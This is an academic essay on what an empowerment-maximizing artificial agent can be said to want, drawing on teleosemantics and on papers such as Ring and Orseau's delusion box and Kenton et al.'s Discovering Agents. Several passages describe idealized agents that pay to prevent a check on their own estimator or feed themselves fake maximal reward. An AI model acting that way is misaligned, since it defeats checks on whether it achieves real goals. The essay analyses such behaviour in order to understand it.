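The agent that wants control and the agent that wants a high estimate would behave differently if they could check the estimate. Suppose an agent has 2 bits of control in a safe room, where its estimator also returns 2. In a second room, the estimator returns 3, but the agent knows that its real control there is equally likely to be 3 bits or 0. It can find out which before choosing a room, but checking subtracts 0.1 bits from whatever it wants. If its real control in the second room is 0, the check also corrects the estimator.

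| | Best average without checking | Average with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that wants control | 2 (in the safe room) | 2.4 |
| Agent that wants a high estimate | 3 (in the second room) | 2.4 |

Without checking, the first agent would choose the safe room, because the second room would give it an average of only 1.5 bits of control. With checking, it gets 3 bits half the time and the safe room's 2 bits otherwise, which averages 2.5 bits minus whatever the check uses up. It therefore checks, and would give up as much as half a bit to do so. The agent that wants a high estimate goes straight to the second room, since checking could only lower its estimate of 3 bits. It would give up as much as half a bit to prevent a check, even one that used up nothing.

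This result depends on how far the agent trusts its estimator. Let q be the probability that the control in the second room is real. To an agent that wants control, a free check is worth

$$\min(q,\; 2-2q)$$

bits. At a cost of 0.1, the agent gains from checking only if q is between 0.1 and 0.95. An agent that wanted control but was 99 percent sure of its estimator would walk straight into the second room, just like an agent that wanted a high estimate. The planner on the grid doesn't represent any such probability. It treats whatever its model yields as its empowerment, so it would never pay to check, and its failure to check is no evidence about what it wants. The test works only for an agent that represents how reliable its own estimator is.

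The false estimate must also last. If the agent started pressing buttons in the second room and soon learned that they did nothing, its estimate would fall to 0 anyway. An agent that wanted high estimates over the long run would foresee this and check, for the same reason as the other agent.

A variant could distinguish an agent that wants to control the world from one that wants to control its sensors. Suppose the safe room gives 2 bits of control over visible parts, while the second room is certain to offer eight different readings, produced with equal odds by a machine or a screen. An agent that wanted to control the parts would again get 2.4 by checking which it was, and 2 without checking. An agent that wanted to control its sensors would enter the second room at once and get 3, because checking wouldn't change its choice. This test requires an agent that represents the causes of its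 readings, which neither the planner nor the learner does.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau work out how different agents would behave if they had a delusion box. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program. The box runs the program on the observation from the world and passes the result to the agent. The program can leave the observation unchanged or replace it with any other.

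They consider four idealized agents, three of which would use the box. The reward-seeker would use it to show itself the maximum reward of 1. Let p be the probability it gives to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than p, and not using it is worth less than p r̄ + (1 − p), so the agent will use the box by the time

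$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If r̄ is one half, this happens when p exceeds two-thirds. An agent whose goal is a certain series of observations would feed itself the shortest series that counts as success. An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs correctly would make them easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid using the box constantly, because observations it made up itself would teach it little about the outside world. Ring and Orseau conclude that the other three are interested "only in some inner value".

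They don't discuss an empowerment maximizer, which the box would affect differently. Such an agent could program the box to give it any reading its sensors allow. If its camera could return 1,024 different images, it would have log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, of sensor control. Since empowerment measures what an agent *could* do, it would have all 10 bits even if it never altered an observation. The box also goes wherever the agent goes, so the agent's empowerment would be 10 bits everywhere, and it would have no reason to prefer the workshop to an empty cupboard. An agent that wanted control over the parts on the workbench would still go to the workshop. The box could therefore help distinguish a desire for sensor control from a desire for world control.

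Ring and Orseau's model can't be used to distinguish a desire for certain readings from a desire for a high register value, because the reward arrives as part of the observation. They also start from the quantity each agent maximizes and work out how it would behave. To find out what an unfamiliar agent wants, one has to start from its behavior instead.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a way to identify agents by experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as something that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. A rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't be a different size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat alone wouldn't adapt if someone altered the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have made it differently if they had known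 it would be used that way, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. For the same reason, they count a reinforcement learner's training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

The main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. The mouse can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. There is a 90 percent chance that the cheese is on the right, so the mouse heads right. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slipped, and the mouse knew this, it would head left instead. To test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake, the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, then changes the ice again. The mouse no longer adapts, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

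In general, a variable matters to an agent for its own sake if, after the experimenter removes the variable's effects on everything else, the agent still adapts to changes in how the variable behaves. The table applies this test to the four candidates. The learner retrains after each change. The planner is a present-estimator planner, which scores future places with its current estimator. Its model includes each change. The planner's estimate and register value in the table are those it will have after it moves.

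| Candidate | Effect the experimenter removes | What she then changes | Learner adapts | Planner adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World control | Parts on readings | Which parts the buttons produce | No | No |
| Sensor control | Readings on the estimate | How many readings the buttons produce | No | Yes |
| High estimate | Estimate on the register value | Where the estimator makes errors | No | No |
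| High register value | None | Where the register value is high | Yes | No |

The test suggests that the learner wants a high register value and the planner wants sensor control. A planner that adds up the numbers it expects to find in its register would give the same test results as the learner.

These verdicts assume, as Kenton and colleagues do, that agents respond optimally to every change, which excludes an agent that hates empowerment and always chooses badly. They also acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If she left out the register value, the learner would appear to want the estimate, and if she left out the estimate too, it would appear to want sensor control.

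The goals assigned to a learner also depend on how detailed the model of it is. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common kind of learner in which an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic" that predicts reward. In a detailed model, these are two agents. The actor's goal is to take the action the critic rates highest, and the critic's goal is to predict reward accurately. In a coarser model, they form one agent whose goal is reward. A learner that includes a decoder could have three parts with different goals, since training rewards the decoder for inferring actions correctly, not for finding places with more control.

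The verdict on the learner is also uncertain because Kenton and colleagues require the agent to be aware of the experimenter's changes, as the mouse has to know about the ice. The learning rule can detect a change only through the register. When the experimenter stops the estimate from affecting the register, the learner stops adapting to changes in the estimate, but this may be only because the learning rule can no longer detect them. It doesn't follow that the learner cared only about the register. The verdict on the planner is more secure, because an engineer can write each change into the planner's model and see whether the planner chooses a different room.

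## Whether the indeterminacy can be accepted or removed

The theories imply different contents for the example agent's desire, and within a single theory the content can depend on a further choice, such as which period of training counts. One could keep looking for a fact that decides between the candidates, or accept that the desire has no single content and ask how bad that would be.

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, accepts that the content of simple states like the frog's is indeterminate. On this view, which he calls "indeterminacy realism", some representations lack a unique content, so a theory that implies this is correct about them.

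### Baldness and frogs

Bergman compares the frog's state to the vague word "bald". Nothing determines exactly how many hairs a bald man may have, but people still communicate well with the word because its indeterminacy has limits. It would be wrong to apply it to a man with a full head of hair, or to an electron. The philosopher Saul Kripke described a much worse indeterminacy. If nothing but a speaker's past uses determined a word's meaning, any future use would fit some rule that also fitted those past uses, and the word would mean nothing. Bergman thinks the frog's state is more like "bald" than like Kripke's case, because although it might be about a speck, a fly or food, nobody thinks it is about distant helicopters.

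Bergman also argues that the frog's state is in fact indeterminate. Philosophers disagree about which theory of content is right and about what the right theory should imply about the frog. Some want the content to make sense of the frog's behaviour, which favours food, while others want it to match what the frog can tell apart, which favours specks. Bergman explains this disagreement by proposing that the state has several contents and each side has noticed a different one. The disagreement is at best suggestive evidence of indeterminacy, since people also disagree about questions that have definite answers.

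The comparison with vagueness is weaker than it looks. Martínez points out that this kind of indeterminacy would remain even if someone replaced every vague term with a precise one. Even if "peach" and "orange round thing" both had exact definitions, Democritus's state could still be about either.

Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He calls the set of contents that a theory allows for a state its "indeterminacy profile". The profile of "my mother is tall" might include "at least 179.9 cm" and "at least 180 cm". But a set has definite members, whereas there seems to be no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable ways of making "tall" exact. Making the profile itself indeterminate doesn't help, because a sentence that qualified for both {P, Q} and {Q, R} would have the profile {P, Q, R}. Bergman concludes that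 vagueness is probably a different phenomenon and no longer relies on it.

In its place, he proposes two tests for any theory of content, whether or not it gives each state a single content. *Extensional adequacy* requires the theory to account for the contents that people actually attribute. *Theoretical adequacy* requires it to account for content's roles in setting a standard that a state can fail to meet, making sense of behaviour, and carrying information about the world. Bergman argues that a theory can give the frog's state several contents and still do well on both tests. A researcher will naturally speak of insects when studying how frogs survive and of specks when studying how they process information.

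The example agent's profile would contain the four candidates, but Bergman's defence fits them less well. "Speck" and "insect" describe the same object, while the four candidates lie along a chain. Bergman's test case, a simple theory, also allows the frog's state to be about the image on its retina, which most theorists find highly implausible. He leaves open whether to accept this content or adopt a theory that excludes it. The agent's sensor readings correspond to the retinal image, so the kind of content that most theorists find implausible for the frog is one of the main candidates for the agent. His 2021 paper also sets desires aside.

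### What an indefinite desire predicts

People attribute desires partly to explain behaviour. If there is no fact about whether the agent wants control of the world or a large number in its memory, it is unclear how its desire could explain anything it does.

Bergman replies that each content of the frog's inner state contributes part of the explanation. The frog's strike makes more sense if an insect is there, but the state is a better sign of a speck, so mentioning both tells us more than mentioning only one. He notes that this works only because the two contents are compatible, since a state that meant both "there is an insect" and "there is no insect" would explain nothing.

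The four candidates for what the agent wants are compatible in the lit workshop, but they lead to different choices in the four rooms described earlier. Suppose the agent knows what each of those rooms offers, and there are two more rooms. One is an empty hallway, where all four quantities are 0. The other is a small booth with a screen that can show only two images, so it offers no world control, 1 bit of sensor control, an estimate of 1, and a register value of 1.

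If we say that the agent wants control but leave open which of the four candidates we mean, we can still predict that it will avoid both new rooms, because under each candidate, one of the original rooms offers more. We can't predict which original room it will enter, because each is the best under one candidate. An indefinite desire rules out an option only when that option isn't the best under any candidate.

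On the grid, the prediction is the same under every candidate, and as definite as any other: the agent will head for the open floor. The indefinite attribution loses predictive power only in places like the four rooms. It also leaves room for further evidence. If the informed agent kept choosing the booth, that would be evidence that it wanted sensor control.

We can predict from the planner's code that it will enter the room with the highest estimate, without attributing a desire to it. But the code doesn't settle whether entering the room with the dead buttons is a mistake. The content of a desire is supposed to provide a standard for that, and indefinite content can provide one only with a rule for combining the candidate contents.

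### When an indefinite desire is satisfied

Supervaluationism, a theory of vague language that Bergman compares with his own, suggests such a rule. According to this theory, "he is bald" is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making "bald" precise, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither. By analogy, the agent's desire is satisfied if every candidate is met, frustrated if none is, and otherwise neither.

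For a maximizer, let a move meet a candidate if it increases that quantity. Suppose the agent starts in the empty hallway.

| Room the agent enters | World control | Sensor control | Estimate | Register value | Its desire is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop with the lamp on | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Satisfied |
| Workshop with the machine seized up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Frustrated |
| Workshop with the camera covered | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
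| Booth with a screen | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Room the model gets wrong | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Neither |

In an ordinary workshop, working or broken, the rule gives the same result as each candidate would alone. In the booth, three quantities rise and world control doesn't, so the desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated. An indefinite desire therefore differs from a desire for at least one of the four things, which the booth would satisfy, and from a desire for all four together, which it would frustrate.

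The verdict also depends on which outside variables count. If the only acceptable version of world control includes the image on the screen, all four quantities are 2 in the booth and the desire is satisfied. If versions with and without the screen are both acceptable, the verdict is again "neither".

The number of candidates a situation meets doesn't show how close it comes to satisfying the desire, because that number depends on how finely we divide the chain. The booth meets three candidates and the covered workshop meets one, but adding control over the signal in the camera cable as a fifth candidate would raise the booth's count to four without changing anything in the booth. Bergman suggests giving each content a number for how well it plays its roles, based on measures from Martínez. For the frog, these are how likely the content is to be true when the state occurs, and how much the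 frog gains when it is true. Bergman doesn't propose equivalent measures for desires.

The rule has a drawback when the agent makes mistakes. In the room that its model gets wrong, an agent that judges by its estimate will believe its desire is satisfied when it is neither satisfied nor frustrated. But such an agent can never believe its desire is satisfied when it is frustrated, because frustration requires that the estimate hasn't risen either. So as long as a high estimate is on the list, the agent can be only partly wrong about whether it has what it wants, whereas the man with the treacherous friend is completely wrong. Bergman, who treats correctness as a matter of degree, might accept this. Anyone who thinks that the agent among the dead buttons has simply failed to get what it wants has a reason to take the estimate and the register value off the list.

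### Why the problem need not spread to people

Most philosophers would not accept indeterminacy in frogs if that meant accepting it in people. Bergman argues that human beliefs avoid this indeterminacy because people reach them by inference and use them in further inferences.

A belief that there is a fly in the room can come from a glimpse, a buzz or someone's remark. Since it has no single sensory trigger, it is hard to say that it is about its trigger. It could be about a long list of triggers, but learning makes the list unstable. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore specks that follow the pop of an air gun. If its inner state were about specks, the frog would now be failing to register things that were really there, and we would have to say that it had learned badly, although it had become better at finding food. It seems more natural to say that the state was about flies or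 food all along. (Bergman credits Schulte with the alternative that the state's content changes as the frog learns.)

The actions a belief leads to narrow its content further. The frog's state leads only to a snap of the tongue, so its content could be anything that makes the snap worthwhile. A person who believes there is a fly in the room might open a window, cover the food or fetch a swatter. These actions succeed under different conditions, but they all depend on there being a fly.

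Bergman calls the argument "somewhat impressionistic". His later paper acknowledges a difficult case from Martínez, in which someone believes that there was food inside an erupting volcano. No one could have acted successfully on such a belief, so past successes may not determine its content. Bergman is optimistic that teleosemantics can handle the case but leaves the defence for another time.

A similar argument may work for desires. A woman who wants machine parts might repair the machine, order parts from a supplier or borrow some, depending on what she believes. All these actions would tend to get her parts, but few would get her pictures of parts. The planner's number, however, comes only from the model and is used only to choose the next move. So we can regard the planner's desire as indefinite without concluding that hers is.

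This also suggests that an engineer could make the agent's desire more definite by changing the agent. Artiga and Martínez instead try to reduce the indeterminacy by changing how a theory selects or constructs contents.

### One object, many images

Certain cells in a toad's brain respond in the same way to an object one centimetre high whether it takes up 2 degrees of the toad's view from far away or 32 degrees from very close. This ability to register a stable property despite changing sensory input is called *perceptual constancy*. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, uses it against the distality problem. He argues that if many different retinal patterns normally produce the same response, the response is about the object, because the object is always present when the response occurs and no single retinal pattern is.

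The response could still represent "this pattern or that pattern or that one". Schulte therefore adds that a perceptual state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the one we can describe with the fewest "or"s. If several causes are equally natural, it represents the most immediate one.

Suppose the example agent gets a mechanism of this kind, which assigns one code to each part regardless of brightness. The workshop now has a dimmer with four settings, and the agent chooses a setting along with one of the eight buttons. A planner that counts raw images can produce 8 × 4 = 32 of them, or 5 bits, so it would rate this workshop above one with a fixed lamp. A planner that counts codes can produce only eight, or 3 bits, so it would rate the two workshops equally. In this way, constancy helps separate control over the parts from control over the raw readings.

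Constancy mechanisms only partly settle whether a perceptual response is about a property of the object or a feature of the input. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, objects that these mechanisms rely on stable features of the input itself. In his example, a white surface reflects 6 units of light and the grey surface next to it reflects 3. When the light dims by half, they reflect 3 and 1.5. A visual system that treats the brightest region as white will respond to the white surface in the same way both times, but the same region of the input is also the brightest both times. If uneven lighting makes the grey surface reflect more light than the white one, the system will wrongly treat the grey surface as white. Its response may therefore be about the brightest region of the input and not about whiteness.

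Similarly, the agent's code might represent a pattern that all images of a part share. A screen could display that pattern, so a planner that counted codes would still favor the booth. Constancy also doesn't separate control from a high estimate or a high register value, because the program computes the estimate and the register value from the codes.

### Several routes to one fact

Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, thinks Schulte's proposal is a special case of an older one from Dretske. An animal may detect the same thing in several ways, perhaps with different senses. For example, a kangaroo rat might enter the same inner state when it sees a rattlesnake and when it hears one. Since either the sight or the sound can produce the state, it isn't about either of them.

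The rat's state could still be about "the sight or the sound", as with the bacteria that have a second guide. Dretske answered that some animals learn new signs. If the rat can learn to recognize the snake's smell, no fixed list of sensations covers everything that might produce the state. Garson adds that the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs the animal learns, rather than to a particular list. He prefers this to Schulte's requirement of naturalness, which he considers ad hoc. *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (Schulte 2022) defends Schulte's original proposal against Garson.

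An engineer could give the example agent scales and a microphone as well as a camera, and let any of them indicate which part the machine has made. The screen in the booth affects only the camera, and the scales would show that nothing was there. If imitations cause false readings from the camera and the scales in one room out of ten each, independently, both are wrong in only one room out of a hundred. Having several ways of detecting the parts therefore separates control over the parts from control over any one sensor's readings, and being able to learn new ways separates it from control over any fixed set of readings.

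But the routes meet before the program calculates the estimate, so they don't distinguish wanting control from wanting a high estimate. To distinguish them, the agent would need more than one way to find out *how much control it has*. It might compare its model's prediction with a record of what happened when it pressed the buttons. If each source could correct the other, the agent would treat both numbers as evidence of something else, so neither would be a good candidate for what it wants. Even this wouldn't help with the learner's register, because anything that changes the learner's policy must pass through it.

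### A model of the sensors

Constancy and multiple routes can both work in an agent that doesn't know it has sensors. A more sophisticated agent might model the parts on the workbench, the image on the screen and the condition of the camera as separate variables, and predict its readings from all three. In the booth, it could work out that its buttons change the image but not the parts.

Such a model lets the agent distinguish control of the world from control of its sensors. Which one the agent wants still depends on whether it chooses rooms by their readings or by the workbench variable.

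A model of the camera also doesn't let an agent distinguish its control from its estimate of that control, because the agent can know exactly how its camera works and never consider that its own calculation might be wrong. To make that distinction, the agent must represent how reliable its estimator is, just as it must represent the register to have a desire about it.

### Whether competence guarantees such a model

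An engineer might hope to avoid building in any of this, because an agent that could do enough different things would have to learn how the world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent receives a goal and then chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve every such goal with a probability at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, so δ measures how far it may fall short.

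They also assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities governing what happens never change. The agent has at least two actions and observes the whole state. For simplicity, they assume that it doesn't choose at random.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who knows the agent's policy, meaning what it would do for each goal and history, can work out an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

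$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. A competent agent tends to pursue the one it is more likely to achieve, so enough of these choices reveal the probabilities. If P is one half and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for an agent that can handle 11 subgoals in a row, and about 0.07 for one that can handle 101. The method also worked in an experiment with 20 states and five actions, where the trained agents failed some goals completely but did well on average.

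The result depends on the agent planning over several steps and having many goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state even if its policy contains no information about these probabilities. The example agent has at most one goal, so the theorem doesn't imply that the trained learner contains a model of anything.

Even for an agent with many goals, the theorem doesn't settle what the agent's model is about. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state, so its readings can't differ from the state of the world. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent that saw only part of the state would have to learn about hidden variables. Suppose we treat the readings as the states and apply the theorem to an agent in the booth or the second workshop, where the same buttons lead to the same readings. A competent agent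 must then have learned how its buttons affect its readings, but it could have learned exactly the same thing in both rooms.

Harder goals might expose the difference. If a door in the second workshop opened only when the agent inserted a real part, an agent that had to get through it would need to distinguish parts from pictures, or at least readings that lead to an open door from readings that don't. This would push it towards a model with something like a variable for the parts. But the parts would then be partly hidden, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

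Richens and colleagues also point out that their proof shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it or knows it in any deeper sense. Even an agent that did plan with its model could use it for very different ends. If the states included the workbench, the camera and the register, the agent could use the same model to work out how to make more kinds of part, produce more images or write 99 to the register. The model's accuracy would not be evidence that the agent wanted one of these more than another.
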